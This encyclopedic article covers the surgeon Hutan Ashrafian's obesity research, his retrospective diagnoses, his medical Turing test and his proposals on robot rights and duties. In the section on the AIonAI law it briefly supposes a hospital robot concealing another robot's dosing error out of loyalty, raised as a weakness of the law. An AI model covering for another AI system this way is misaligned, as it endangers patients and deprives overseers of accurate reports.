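# Hutan Ashrafian: surgeon, medical historian and writer on AI ethics

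## Surgical training, obesity research and medical history, 2000 to 2013

Hutan Ashrafian is a British surgeon and medical researcher who spent many years at Imperial College London. He also writes on philosophy and ancient history. In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), he is known for the AIonAI law, a rule he proposed in 2014 for how intelligent machines should treat one another, and for later papers on whether robots could have rights and duties. He also proposed a medical version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 idea of judging a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a human, and has helped to write standards for studies of medical AI. Before this work, he was a surgical trainee who did laboratory research on obesity and, as a side interest, diagnosed historical figures.

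### Training and posts

Ashrafian took a BSc in immunology and cell pathology at University College London, then a medical degree there in 2000, according to *Hutan Ashrafian*, a copy of an online encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The article lists the medical degree as an MD, but Pen & Sword, which published one of his books, lists an MBBS, the usual first medical degree in England. He then trained in London in children's heart and chest surgery, robotic and general surgery, and bariatric surgery, which treats obesity by operating on the stomach or gut. Surgeons also call it metabolic surgery because it relieves related diseases such as type 2 diabetes.

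His doctorate at Imperial grew out of the obesity work. According to a biography on the bookseller Abbey's website, the thesis dealt with the "global metabolic signature" of bariatric surgery and won several prizes, including one from the Academy of Medical Sciences. Leeds University Business School's *Professor Hutan Ashrafian* gives the subject as computational physiology and metabolic surgery, which is probably the same project. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, funded the doctorate through a research training fellowship.

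Sources disagree about when he became a lecturer. The encyclopedia article says he finished his doctorate in 2015 before becoming a clinical lecturer. But Pretoria News (2012) already called him a lecturer in general surgery at Imperial, and in February 2014 *Imperial Medic diagnoses Da Vinci's Vitruvian Man*, in the college's student newspaper, Felix, gave his title as Clinical Lecturer in Surgery. Either he held the lectureship before he completed his thesis, or the article has the order wrong. Pen & Sword adds that he was a registrar at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. A registrar is a surgeon still in specialist training, below the rank of consultant. A book reviewer called him "a junior surgeon" in 2017, the ordinary British term for a surgeon at that stage.

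The biographical pages warrant some caution. WISH's *Hutan Ashrafian* page, written for a health-policy conference, and his author page at The Conversation contain an identical paragraph, so neither corroborates the other. Most of the superlatives come from Leeds University Business School, which describes him as the "youngest national paediatric cardiothoracic fellow" at Great Ormond Street, London's main children's hospital, without giving a year or an age. The school also credits him with more than 550 publications, with "solving the Simulation Argument" (the philosophical argument that we may be living in a computer simulation) and with discovering a time paradox in general relativity. Pen & Sword credits him with the first pathological analysis of the Great Sphinx and the founding presidency of an Institute of Polymaths. The Wellcome fellowship is better supported than any of these claims,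 since the funding note of a 2011 research paper records it.

The senior figure in this part of Ashrafian's career was Ara Darzi, who holds the Paul Hamlyn Chair of Surgery at Imperial and works in its Department of Surgery and Cancer. Darzi was knighted in 2002, entered the House of Lords in 2007 and served as a junior health minister until 2009. He also leads the Institute of Global Health Innovation (IGHI), the college's institute for health policy and technology, where Ashrafian later held an advisory post. Imperial College London's page *Professor Lord Ara Darzi* lists him as "Co-Director" of the institute in the heading and "Director" in the text.

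### Gastric bypass and gut bacteria

In 2011, Ashrafian and Jia Li, as equal first contributors, published a paper with colleagues in the journal *Gut* on Roux-en-Y gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. The surgeon closes off a small pouch at the top of the stomach, joins the small intestine to it, and reconnects the bypassed stretch further down. Food then skips most of the stomach and meets bile and digestive juices later than usual.

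Bariatric surgery does more than reduce how much food the stomach can hold, which doctors had long supposed was why patients lost weight. In *Benefits of bariatric surgery*, the commentary that *Gut* ran alongside the paper, Cani and Delzenne (2011) pointed out that type 2 diabetes could clear up after such surgery independently of any change in weight. Ashrafian and his co-authors grouped the possible causes under the acronym BRAVE: altered **b**ile flow, **r**educed stomach size, rearranged **a**natomy, disturbance of the **v**agus nerve (which links gut and brain), and changes in **e**nteric (gut) hormones. The 2011 study concerned the role of bacteria alongside these causes.

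The team used male Wistar rats of normal weight so that existing metabolic disease would not affect the results. They randomly assigned the rats to a bypass or a sham operation, in which the surgeon cut into the stomach and intestine and sewed them up again without rerouting anything. The results cover 14 bypass rats and 16 sham rats. Both groups had the same antibiotics before surgery. This design separates the effect of rerouting the gut from the effects of anaesthesia, wounding and drugs.

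The researchers collected urine and stool every two weeks for eight weeks afterwards. They identified small molecules in the samples using nuclear magnetic resonance, a way to determine a molecule's structure from how its atoms respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. They also sequenced a gene that all bacteria carry to identify the kinds present in six rats from each group at weeks 2 and 8.

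The bypassed rats lost 87.5 grams on average, about a quarter of their starting weight, while the sham group gained 77.9 grams. Proteobacteria, a large group of bacteria that includes many gut and hospital microbes, rose 52-fold relative to the sham rats. Firmicutes fell by a factor of 4.5 and Bacteroidetes by a factor of two. Most of the rise in Proteobacteria came from one species, *Enterobacter hormaechei*, which was 200 times as abundant at week 2 and still 43 times as abundant at week 8.

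The bypassed rats' urine also contained more p-cresol compounds, which bacteria make when they break down protein, and less citrate and succinate, which cells use when releasing energy. Their stool contained more GABA, a signalling molecule that prompts the gut to release GLP-1. This hormone curbs appetite and helps control blood sugar. The findings suggested a way that bacteria could contribute to weight loss, in which half-digested food reaches the lower gut, different bacteria thrive on it, and their products act on the animal's hormones.

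The team argued that the bacterial change was at least partly independent of diet, because food intake was similar at weeks 2 and 8 while the bacteria differed markedly. This evidence is only suggestive. The bypassed rats ate about 30% less than the sham group (14.6 grams a day against 20.9), and the study had no third group of sham rats on the smaller ration, so eating less may explain some of the difference between the groups. The links between particular bacteria and particular molecules are correlations, and a few rest on six animals per group. The team also acknowledged possible harms. *E. hormaechei* can cause infections in hospitals, and some of the molecules that rose are toxins that build up in kidney disease, so the long-term effect on health could be good or bad.

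The bacterial finding is still accepted. Li, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) returned to the question with a larger group of institutions, in a paper on how the operation's disturbance of gut bacteria alters the body's chemistry. *Gut Microbiota Contribution to Weight-Independent Glycemic Improvements after Gastric Bypass Surgery* (2023) treats the fall in Firmicutes and the rise in Proteobacteria as an established result of the operation. It also cites accumulating evidence that gut bacteria cause some of the operation's benefits, which the 2011 experiment could not have shown by itself.

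### Pooling studies and scoring tests

An experiment on thirty rats in one laboratory can settle little, and much of Ashrafian's other research combined many studies. The WISH biography lists "evidence synthesis to guide policy decisions" and the diagnostic accuracy of biomarkers among his aims. Both depend on a little arithmetic, as does his later work on medical AI.

A *meta-analysis* is a statistical method that pools the results of separate studies of one question. Suppose that in one study 10 of 20 patients recover from diabetes after surgery (50%), and in another 64 of 80 do (80%). A plain average gives 65%, which lets the small study count as much as the large one. A meta-analysis instead weights each result by its precision, usually one divided by its variance. For a proportion *p* among *n* patients the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the weights here are 80 and 500:

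(80 × 0.50 + 500 × 0.80) / (80 + 500) ≈ 0.76

The pooled estimate is 76%, but it is only as reliable as the studies behind it. If the large study left out patients who did badly, pooling preserves that error and makes the estimate look more precise. A gap as wide as 50% against 80% should also prompt the analyst to check whether the two groups of patients, or the two operations, were alike.

One of the medical signs named after Ashrafian is the "Ashrafian sign" of aortic regurgitation, which the Leeds profile mentions. In this condition, the valve at the heart's main outlet leaks and blood flows back. LITFL's *Aortic Regurgitation Eponymythology*, a history of such signs by emergency physicians, traces the sign to Ashrafian's own 2006 paper in the *International Journal of Cardiology*. He had noticed a patient's eyes moving very slightly forward with each heartbeat, and called this pulsatile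 pseudo-proptosis. The same paper reviewed 31 other named signs of the disease.

In an invented example, 20 people in a group of 200 have a leaking valve, and doctors look for a sign of this kind. They find it in 6 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 30%. They also find it in 9 of the 180 healthy people and correctly clear the other 171, so its specificity is 95%. Of the 15 people who show the sign, 6 are ill, or 40%. In a group of 2,000 with the same 20 patients, the sign would appear in 6 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so fewer than 6% of those who showed it would be ill. The sign's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, but the disease is rarer in the larger one, so false alarms far outnumber true ones.

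Naming a sign after the physician who described it is no evidence that the sign is accurate. Healio's *Aortic Regurgitation* rates the sensitivity of real signs of the disease as low. It explains that so many exist because physicians described them when syphilis often destroyed the valve and nobody could treat it, so they saw very advanced disease. In 2010, researchers used ultrasound to test one older sign, a large drop in blood pressure when the patient raises an arm. They found that the drop was related to being young, not to the state of the valve.

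The "Ashrafian thoracotomy" is harder to verify. It is an incision that runs across the front of the chest and then turns vertically, giving quick access to the heart in an emergency. Leeds University Business School says he described the procedure himself. The copied encyclopedia article supported both eponyms with a single reference, to a 2019 book called *The Square Mile Murder*, whose title does not suggest a surgical text. Editors have since removed the reference and asked for a better one.

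### Diagnosing the dead

Researchers could test the raised-arm sign because they could use ultrasound to confirm who had a leaking valve. Retrospective diagnosis, which means naming a past person's illness from texts, images or remains, usually can't be checked this way. Historians also object that societies understand and describe disease in their own terms, so a modern label may not fit an old description. Poskett (2011), in *Retrospective diagnosis*, wrote that this made him uneasy about the practice. He thought even careful attempts could feel like "an historically embellished version of a multiple choice question", though he admitted to enjoying them.

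Ashrafian's most widely reported attempt concerned Tutankhamun, the Egyptian king who died at about 19. Earlier writers had blamed murder, leprosy, tuberculosis, malaria, sickle-cell anaemia, a snake bite or a fall from a chariot, according to a list that Museum of the Weird reprinted from *New Scientist*. Ashrafian thought they had all overlooked the king's family. In *Familial epilepsy in the pharaohs of ancient Egypt's eighteenth dynasty* (2012), he reviewed the medical literature on Tutankhamun and his relatives and proposed that they shared an inherited form of temporal lobe epilepsy, in which seizures begin in the part of the brain behind the temples.

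Ashrafian had no direct evidence of epilepsy, so he inferred it from several clues. The abstract of Ashrafian (2012) lists recurring religious visions, probable neurological disease and gynaecomastia, which is enlarged breast tissue in men. The evidence for gynaecomastia comes from sculptures and paintings that show Tutankhamun and others close to him with feminine figures. HuffPost UK's *Tutankhamun, New Death Theory Claims Pharoah's 'Moobs' Indicated Epilepsy* gives the proposed mechanism. The temporal lobe connects with parts of the brain that release hormones, and seizures can alter the hormones involved in sexual development.

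Ashrafian relied on inscriptions and religious history for evidence of the visions. Tuthmosis IV, an earlier king of the dynasty, had a religious experience in the middle of a sunny day and recorded it on a stone near the Great Sphinx. Akhenaten had stronger visions and raised the sun-disk, Aten, above all other gods, in what may be the first monotheistic religion on record. The Daily Grail quotes both stories from *New Scientist*. Ashrafian told the magazine that in people with this epilepsy, sunlight produces "the same sort of stimulation to the mind and religious zeal"; The Teeming Brain (2012) reproduced the passage. In Time's *Did King Tutankhamen Die From Epilepsy?*, he suggested that a seizure might also have made Tutankhamen fall and break his leg.

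Each clue has a more ordinary explanation. Egyptian royal art followed conventions, so a body shape shared by several kings may reflect a style of sculpture. A king who announced a vision on a public monument was also claiming a god's favour, and a broken leg can have many causes.

The rival accounts rest on physical evidence from Tutankhamun's mummy. In National Geographic (2010), a member of the team that scanned it reported that a hole in the skull, once taken as proof of a fatal blow, was made during mummification, and that the king had perhaps died soon after fracturing his left leg. Bible History Daily's *Epilepsy, Tutankhamun and Monotheism* notes that the leg was infected and that a 2010 study found DNA from a malaria parasite. These findings do not prove what killed him either, but another laboratory can check them. According to Scientific American's *Tutankhamen's Familial DNA Tells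 Tale of Boy Pharaoh's Disease and Incest*, the family intermarried and had physical defects. This gives Ashrafian some indirect support because it makes some inherited disorder more plausible, though it does not favour epilepsy over any other.

Howard Markel, a medical historian at the University of Michigan, was the specialist reporters quoted most. He called the theory "fascinating and plausible" but almost impossible to prove, because there is no definitive genetic test for epilepsy. He was more doubtful about the larger claim about religion, saying, "It's a nice idea, but we don't know." A writer at Living Well With Epilepsy was annoyed by the episode. She thought the theory was completely speculative and the newspaper versions were worse than the original, because they added to the existing stigma around epilepsy. Markel's verdict seems right. The paper shows that one disease could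 account for a scattered set of clues, but it doesn't help readers judge how likely that disease is compared with malaria or a bad fracture.

Ashrafian made a more modest diagnosis in a short 2011 note on the *Vitruvian Man*, Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of ideal human proportions. He pointed to a rounded fullness above the left groin, where an inguinal hernia would appear. In this kind of hernia, tissue from the abdomen bulges through a weak point in the groin. Leonardo studied both living models and corpses, and physicians in Florence knew about hernias, so the model may have had one or even died of its complications. When the press noticed the note three years later, Ashrafian told The Huffington Post (2014) that in an adult man a lump in that place is "most likely diagnosed as a hernia". That is fair for patients, but nobody can press on the lump in a drawing or ask the man to cough, and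 it may be no more than the way Leonardo drew a line. The note is inconsistent about this. It describes the hernia as a possibility but ends with the claim that the note "reveals the presence of a hernia" in the drawing.

Most of Ashrafian's books are part of this historical work. They include *Warrior Origins* (2014), on the legends behind kung-fu and karate, *Surgical Philosophy* (2015), which pairs surgical practice with Sun Tzu's *Art of War*, and a series of chronological "diaries" of Hannibal, Alexander the Great and the heroes of Homer. *Julius Caesar's Disease* (2016), written with the palaeopathologist Francesco Galassi, centres on a diagnosis. It expands their 2015 letter to a neurology journal, *Has the diagnosis of a stroke been overlooked in the symptoms of Julius Caesar?*

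Galassi and Ashrafian proposed that Caesar had transient ischaemic attacks, or mini-strokes, rather than epilepsy, the usual diagnosis. These attacks are brief interruptions of the blood supply to part of the brain. According to Malay Mail's (2015) account of the letter, the two drew on reports of vertigo, dizziness and limb weakness. They argued that doctors had dismissed a cardiovascular cause only because Caesar was supposedly otherwise well. In the book, they answered the objection that arterial disease is a product of modern diets by pointing to signs of it in Egyptian mummies. They also suggested that the epilepsy story might have spread without being true because the ancients could read epilepsy as a sign of divine favour or divine anger, which made it useful to both Caesar's admirers and his enemies.

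Caesar's followers cremated him, so any diagnosis must rest on texts alone. The fullest accounts, by Plutarch and Suetonius, date from more than a century after his death and disagree with each other. Reading them as a doctor's notes is risky for either diagnosis. Reviewing *Julius Caesar's Disease* for the British Society for the History of Medicine, Retsas (2017) praised its research and its printing of the Greek and Latin beside the translations, but its case for mini-strokes did not persuade him. He wrote that passages from Plutarch and Appian quoted in the book "strongly support" epilepsy, and that the ancient evidence for it is better for Caesar than for any other historical figure. He also remarked that the book condemns showy speculation but often engages in it. On the evidence the book prints, mini-strokes remain possible, but epilepsy is the better guess.

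## A medical Turing test and a law between robots, 2013 to 2014

Ashrafian's first work on AI applied the arithmetic of medical signs to machines. In *A novel modification of the Turing test for artificial intelligence and robotics* (2015), Ashrafian, Darzi and Thanos Athanasiou, a heart surgeon at Imperial, proposed a way to score medical software and robots on how closely they resemble human practitioners. They saw a need to assess the growing number of diagnostic programs and robots that developers were building to meet rising demand for better healthcare. A medical robotics journal accepted the paper on 8 December 2013, put it online on 20 January 2014 and printed it in March 2015.

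The order of his papers is the best evidence for how he got from there to robot ethics. His proposal for a law between robots went online in the same month as the Turing test paper. On 22 January 2014, *Science and Engineering Ethics* received a third article, *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities* (Ashrafian, 2014), on robots' duties. Its introduction connected the earlier two. He wrote that machines of near-human or greater ability need more careful appraisal, and that the prospect of some being conscious had led people to consider rights and laws for them. This explains how the subjects fit together, but not what drew him to them. Since the first two papers appeared so close together, he was probably working on both at once, and the practical problem may not have come first by much.

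### Scoring the judge

In Turing's 1950 version of the test, the judge talks to a hidden computer and a hidden person at the same time. In his 1952 version, each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw a risk that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time.

Ashrafian and colleagues treated the judge in a Turing test as a diagnostic test. The judge questions a hidden player and decides whether it is a machine, much as a doctor looks for a sign and decides whether a patient is ill. Because the organisers know which players are machines, they can work out the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then pool the results of many trials in a meta-analysis.

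Tripathi, Augustin and colleagues later used a very similar design in a radiology study, *Turing test-inspired method for analysis of biases* (2022), and described it in more detail. They gave a blinded examiner a known human for comparison, then a series of test subjects that might be human or machine. They checked each verdict against the truth and allowed the same machine to be tested repeatedly. The wording is also similar. In his abstract, Ashrafian promises "quantifiable diagnostic precision and statistical effect-size robustness", and Tripathi and colleagues promise "verifiable diagnostic precision and statistical effect-size resilience". They nevertheless described the technique as one "that has never been implemented before" and did not cite the earlier paper.

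Here is an invented example of the scoring. A judge holds 100 conversations, half with machines and half with people.

| | Judge answers "machine" | Judge answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 machines | 30 | 20 |
| 50 humans | 5 | 45 |

The judge's sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%, and the specificity is 45/50, or 90%. The *diagnostic odds ratio* combines the two. It divides the odds that the judge answers "machine" when facing a machine (30 to 20) by the odds of that answer when facing a person (5 to 45):

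(30 × 45) / (20 × 5) = 13.5

If the judge could not tell machines from people, the odds would be the same for both and the ratio would be 1. With only a hundred conversations, the estimate of 13.5 is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 4.6 to 40), which is one reason to pool trials.

Counting both kinds of error also deals with Turing's worry about timid jurors. A judge who always answers "machine" gets all 50 machines right and all 50 people wrong, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

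Real judges also tend to favour one answer over the other. In *An Image Turing Test on Realistic Gastroscopy Images*, 19 specialists tried to tell real pictures of the stomach from computer-generated ones, and were right 61.3% of the time on average. One had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 42%, and another had 56% and 90%. Their odds ratios were similar, at about 9.6 and 11.5, so they differed mostly in which answer they favoured when unsure. Comparing sensitivity alone would make the first look far more skilled. Statisticians therefore prefer to pool sensitivity and specificity jointly in a bivariate meta-analysis, as Tripathi and colleagues did.

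The odds ratio is also better than a simple pass mark. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* tested GatorTronGPT, a language model for medical text, and counted it as passing if physicians took its notes for human work more than 30% of the time. The machine in the invented example would also pass, because the judge took 20 of the 50 machines for people, even though the judge could clearly tell the two groups apart. GatorTronGPT did better than the invented machine. Two physicians each read 30 of its notes and 30 by human doctors. Together they correctly labelled 22 of 60 machine notes and 37 of 60 human ones, which gives an odds ratio of 0.93. The physicians' separate ratios were about 0.6 and 1.5, so neither physician's results alone would have given as clear a picture.

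An odds ratio well below 1 is easy to misread. Tripathi and colleagues asked ten radiologists to look at outlines of infected lung tissue and decide whether a radiologist or an AI model had drawn them. The paper defines true negatives in two incompatible ways, but if its four categories have their usual meanings, the radiologists correctly labelled only 34 of 113 AI outlines and 29 of 87 human ones. Tripathi and colleagues counted this as a strong result for the model. But the odds ratio is about 0.2, which is as far from 1, the value for indistinguishable outlines, as a ratio of nearly 5. The radiologists could tell the two kinds of outline apart but usually labelled them the wrong way round. The researchers had told them to judge by accuracy, so the radiologists may have assumed that the better outlines were drawn by other radiologists.

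### What resemblance leaves out

A judge can be certain that a machine wrote some medical advice and still not know whether to follow it. *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* measured the two things separately. Its researchers asked ear, nose and throat consultants to rate advice from doctors and from three small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers:

| Source of the advice | Raters identified it correctly | Raters thought it potentially hazardous |
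|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 99% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 98% | 32% |
| Llama 3 | 97% | 54% |

The three models are practically tied on a Turing test, but Llama 3's advice worried the consultants far more often than Mistral Nemo's. These are 2024 models, so the hazard figures are a poor guide to newer systems, but the gap between the Turing test results and the hazard figures would matter for any system. The consultants may also have spotted the machines simply by the length of their answers, since the doctors' typical answer was 20 words long and the models' ran from 53 to 99.

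The test can also mislead by failing a useful program. One that finds tumours no radiologist can see would be easy to identify as a machine, but it would help patients. Tripathi and colleagues accepted that their test should not replace checks of a system's accuracy, safety and usefulness. Powell (2019) went further in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, arguing that many medical decisions depend on value judgements, and that a doctor needs empathy to reach a shared decision with a patient when the risks are uncertain. He thought imitation was the wrong goal and that medical AI should prove itself in practice as a supplement to doctors.

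The modified test is most useful when developers want their output to resemble the real thing. The team behind *GenECG*, a set of artificial heart tracings for training other AI systems, showed health professionals 30 synthetic and 30 real images in each round and used their comments to make the next batch more realistic. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) includes a Turing test of simulated patients, which should resemble real ones if students are to practise on them. For diagnostic software, accuracy matters more than resemblance, and Ashrafian addressed it years later in work on STARD-AI, a reporting checklist for studies of AI diagnosis.

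### Brotherhood among machines

Ashrafian's other paper of January 2014, *AIonAI: A Humanitarian Law of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, starts from the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 story, "Runaround". Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which puts the protection of humanity as a whole above all three. Roboticists still find the laws a convenient reference point. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), for example, includes them among its hand-written "constitutions", or sets of rules for robots.

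Ashrafian noticed that these laws, and most later work on robot ethics, concern how robots treat people and hardly cover how robots treat each other. Suppose an owner orders one robot to dismantle another that can think and feel. No human comes to harm, so the First Law does not apply, and the Second requires the robot to obey. The Third covers only a robot's own existence, so it gives the robot no reason to spare the other. The victim must also keep still if the owner orders it to.

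Ashrafian expected future AIs to deal with one another routinely, and thought some would exploit others unless a rule forbade it. His AIonAI law applies to "all robots endowed with comparable human reason and conscience", which "should act towards one another in a spirit of brotherhood".

Most of this comes from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The article declares that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, describes them as endowed with reason and conscience, and calls on them to act in a spirit of brotherhood. The Declaration attributes reason and conscience to everyone without requiring proof, whereas the AIonAI law applies only to AIs that have them. Ashrafian also leaves out the opening statement about freedom and equal rights, although he refers elsewhere in the paper to the inherent dignity and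 inalienable rights of AIs.

Ashrafian gave two reasons for the law. It would help prevent the exploitation and abuse of rational, sentient beings, and how such beings fare would reflect on human morality and the humanity of our civilisation. The two reasons are independent, so someone who doubts that any machine could suffer might still think there is something wrong with a society that builds machines to torment each other. Both kinds of reason are common in this field. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 works, including Ashrafian's, and found that some writers appealed to effects on artificial beings and others to effects on human society.

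### Who qualifies, and who must obey

The law depends on somebody deciding which robots have "comparable human reason and conscience", but it does not specify who. A manufacturer would have a financial reason to deny that its robots qualify, while a robot that talks well could claim to qualify whether or not it does. Ashrafian's modified Turing test would not settle the matter, because an odds ratio of 1 would show that judges could not tell the robot's answers from a person's, which is only weak evidence of a conscience.

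The threshold also fits badly with his first reason. If the aim is to protect beings that can suffer, the criterion should be the ability to suffer, yet the AIonAI law would not protect a robot that felt pain but had no conscience. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the view that suffering is what matters to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought we should ask of other creatures "can they suffer?" and not whether they can reason. Harris and Anthis found that writers on artificial beings invoked sentience or consciousness more often than any other criterion, though some preferred rationality or moral reasoning.

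The law would also not restrain the robots most likely to do harm. It applies only to machines with a conscience, so a clever machine without one could exploit the others without breaking any rule.

The law also doesn't cover people, although owners and designers have far more power over robots than robots have over each other. British research funders had already objected to rules of this form in their principles of robotics, drawn from a 2010 meeting and excerpted in *M5 Readings*. They wrote that Asimov's laws wrongly treat robots "as if they were people", when the humans who design and use them "must be the actual subjects of any law". Ashrafian has a partial answer, since a robot with real reason and conscience could follow a law. But people would still have the duty to build it to care about other robots.

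In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argued that if an AI did not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way, people would owe it similar consideration, and probably something extra because they had made it. This is a better basis for preventing exploitation, because it applies to the people who would decide whether to create such machines and what to use them for.

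Loyalty among robots could also conflict with human interests. If one hospital robot discovered that another had given a patient the wrong dose, reporting the mistake would protect patients but might get the other robot scrapped, and a spirit of brotherhood could be a reason to keep quiet. Asimov's laws have an order of priority for such conflicts, but the AIonAI law does not. Ashrafian supplied one three months later, when he put human needs ahead of robots' needs.

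AI agents now work together in teams, as Ashrafian expected. But his law covers only agents with something like a human conscience, and nobody has established that they have one.

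## Robot duties, rights and mental illness, 2014 onwards

The AIonAI law did not settle what duties robots would have to people, or whether a machine could have duties. Ashrafian addressed both questions in *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities*, published online in April 2014. His main claim is that robots can have rights only if they also take on matching duties, as he thinks people do.

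The paper opens with a story about a border war in which both sides use robots. The stronger side's robots clear the enemy's machines from a piece of land whose capture would probably end the war. Local children then attack the stronger side's robots with projectiles. The robots follow their rules against fighting civilians and don't retaliate, and when some of the children are seriously hurt, they stop to treat them with their own supplies. They lose the ground and the war goes on.

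Ashrafian asks whether the robots should have helped, given that a longer war might kill many more people, and what moral responsibility such machines have in general. He discusses the general question throughout the paper but never settles whether the robots chose rightly, which is a separate question because an agent can be responsible for a bad choice as well as a good one.

### Responsibility in a programmed machine

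A robot does what its programming and circumstances make it do, so it may seem odd to praise it for helping a child. Philosophers have long had the same worry about people. *Determinism* is the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Hard determinists accept it and conclude that nobody has free will or bears responsibility. Libertarians (in the philosophical sense, not the political one) think people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Compatibilists think an agent can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine its actions.

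Ashrafian applies each view to the battlefield. A hard determinist would attribute the robots' kindness to physics and give them no credit for it. He argues that a libertarian would have to grant them something like a soul. A compatibilist could say that engineers had programmed the robots with reason and feeling, and that the robots used these to put the children ahead of their mission. Ashrafian prefers the compatibilist account and supports it with a thought experiment.

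In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the assumption that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Suppose a man decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that someone else stands ready to force the same decision on him if he wavers. The other person never has to step in, so the man still seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

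In Ashrafian's version, a programmer fits Robot A with an implant that will override it if it decides to disregard the welfare of local people. During a battle, Robot A helps some injured children of its own accord, so the implant stays off. Ashrafian concludes that Robot A is responsible for helping, even though it could not have done otherwise.

This supports less than Ashrafian needs. Frankfurt's story works because readers already accept that the man's decision is his own. Whether Robot A's decision is its own is in dispute, since the programmer who fitted the implant may also have written the code that made the robot kind. Ashrafian could answer that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. If a person can be responsible for a decision that those things produced, then having a programmer can't by itself excuse a robot. That answer is fair, but it will persuade only readers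 who already accept compatibilism about people.

He also proposes a test of hard determinism. He writes that if it were true, a supercomputer that knew every past fact could predict people's choices, so if no such computer could exist, hard determinism would be false. This doesn't follow, because determinism means that the past fixes the future, not that anyone could work the future out. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting data can ruin a long forecast even if its laws are deterministic. Prediction can also fail when the forecast affects the outcome. For example, a simple program could read the supercomputer's forecast of whether the program will print 0 or 1, then print the other digit. The program would be deterministic, but every forecast it read would be wrong. If Ashrafian meant an ideal predictor standing outside the world, engineers' failure to build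 one would be no evidence against determinism.

Ashrafian makes a plainer mistake with Frankfurt's later idea that desires come in levels. He gives Robot A a first-order desire to help the injured and a second-order desire to win the war, and says that the conflict makes it less free. For Frankfurt, a second-order desire is a desire about a desire. Smokers who crave a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving, and they are less free if they give in to it. Robot A's desire to win the war isn't about another desire, so the robot just has two conflicting first-order desires. The example can easily be repaired by adding that Robot A wants to act on its concern for the children. But then, when it stops to help, it is doing what it wants to be moved to do, so it is free by Frankfurt's standard. The repair strengthens the case that robots can be responsible and reverses Ashrafian's conclusion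 that Robot A is less free.

### Rights without duties

Ashrafian next rejects a comparison between robots and animals. He argues that it makes no sense to blame an animal for its behaviour, whereas robots with reason and self-awareness would be morally and legally answerable for theirs. He does see similarities. People breed and train guide dogs for a task, much as engineers design and program robots, and he cites work suggesting that wild animals show empathy, trust and reciprocity.

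Animals fit his main claim poorly, because he accepts that people offer them rights where feasible, although nobody can hold an animal to a duty. Infants are a clearer counterexample, since they have a right to protection years before they can owe anyone anything. A being can have interests that others should respect without being able to do right or wrong.

People seem to make the same division in their everyday moral judgements. The Sentience Institute summarises an experiment by Akechi and colleagues (2018), who asked 78 people, 33 of them autistic, how much agency and experience they saw in various beings. Both groups rated robots above dogs and infants for agency, but about the same as rocks for experience. Participants blamed a being more when they saw more agency in it, and gave it more moral consideration when they saw more experience in it.

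Ashrafian could narrow his claim to beings that can have duties. An adult who insists that others keep their promises but breaks his own acts unfairly, and the same might be true of a reasoning robot. The narrower claim is plausible for rights to trade or take part in politics, but it gives no reason to deny protection from pain to a machine that can suffer but can't understand a duty.

### Humans first, and a Roman route to citizenship

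Ashrafian based the duties on two declarations of human responsibilities from 1997 and 1998. Together they supply 14 headings, including truthfulness, non-violence, equality and the rights of children and the elderly. He would apply all of them to robots, but would put human needs first.

His rewritten Article 1 gives every individual, whatever their "technological origin", a primary duty to treat humans humanely and a secondary duty to treat AIs humanely where this doesn't conflict with the first. Unlike the AIonAI law, it binds people as well as machines. Robots would also have to rank human life above their own, and they could not hold political office over humans or impose their culture on them. The rule would not have resolved the dilemma in his story's battle, because the children and the people whom a longer war would kill were all human.

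Ashrafian drew on his interest in ancient history to discuss robots' legal status. Before AD 212, Roman law divided free people into ranks. Citizens had full rights, and people with Latin rights could do business, marry and play some part in the army. Below them were the *peregrini*, free provincials without citizenship. In Ashrafian's account, they could serve as auxiliary soldiers but could not intermarry or do business. He overstates the restriction on business, because peregrini traded widely, though usually without the forms of ownership that Roman law reserved for citizens.

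Robots would start as peregrini, or perhaps with some Latin rights. The law would protect them, and they could work in defence or healthcare, but they could not replicate themselves, hold office, or own land or a business. Ashrafian found a precedent for gradual advancement even among slaves, some of whom managed a fund called a *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the head of the household, but they could eventually use it to buy their freedom. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo had already imagined a digital peculium for robots. In 212, the Edict of Caracalla gave citizenship to all freeborn men in the empire, and Ashrafian suggested that robots might one day become full legal persons in a similar way.

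The robots Ashrafian has in mind would have abilities comparable to a human's. The peregrini had human abilities too, and few people would now defend ranking them below citizens. According to the Sentience Institute, Wareham (2013) argued that an artificial agent capable of reflective self-control has the same moral status as a person. If so, a robot fit for Ashrafian's duties would already deserve equality and should not have to wait for an edict. Ashrafian also acknowledges that Caracalla probably wanted more taxpayers, so the emperor's example doesn't show that robots would be promoted on merit.

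Ashrafian calls the partiality towards humans "fundamental" and gives no condition for ending it, so even a robot that became a full citizen under his scheme would always rank below humans. Some partiality is ordinary, as when parents put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less. But human priority is easiest to defend as a temporary measure. Ashrafian writes that detailed controls belong to the "preliminary phases" of the technology, when people have little experience of such machines and good reason for caution.

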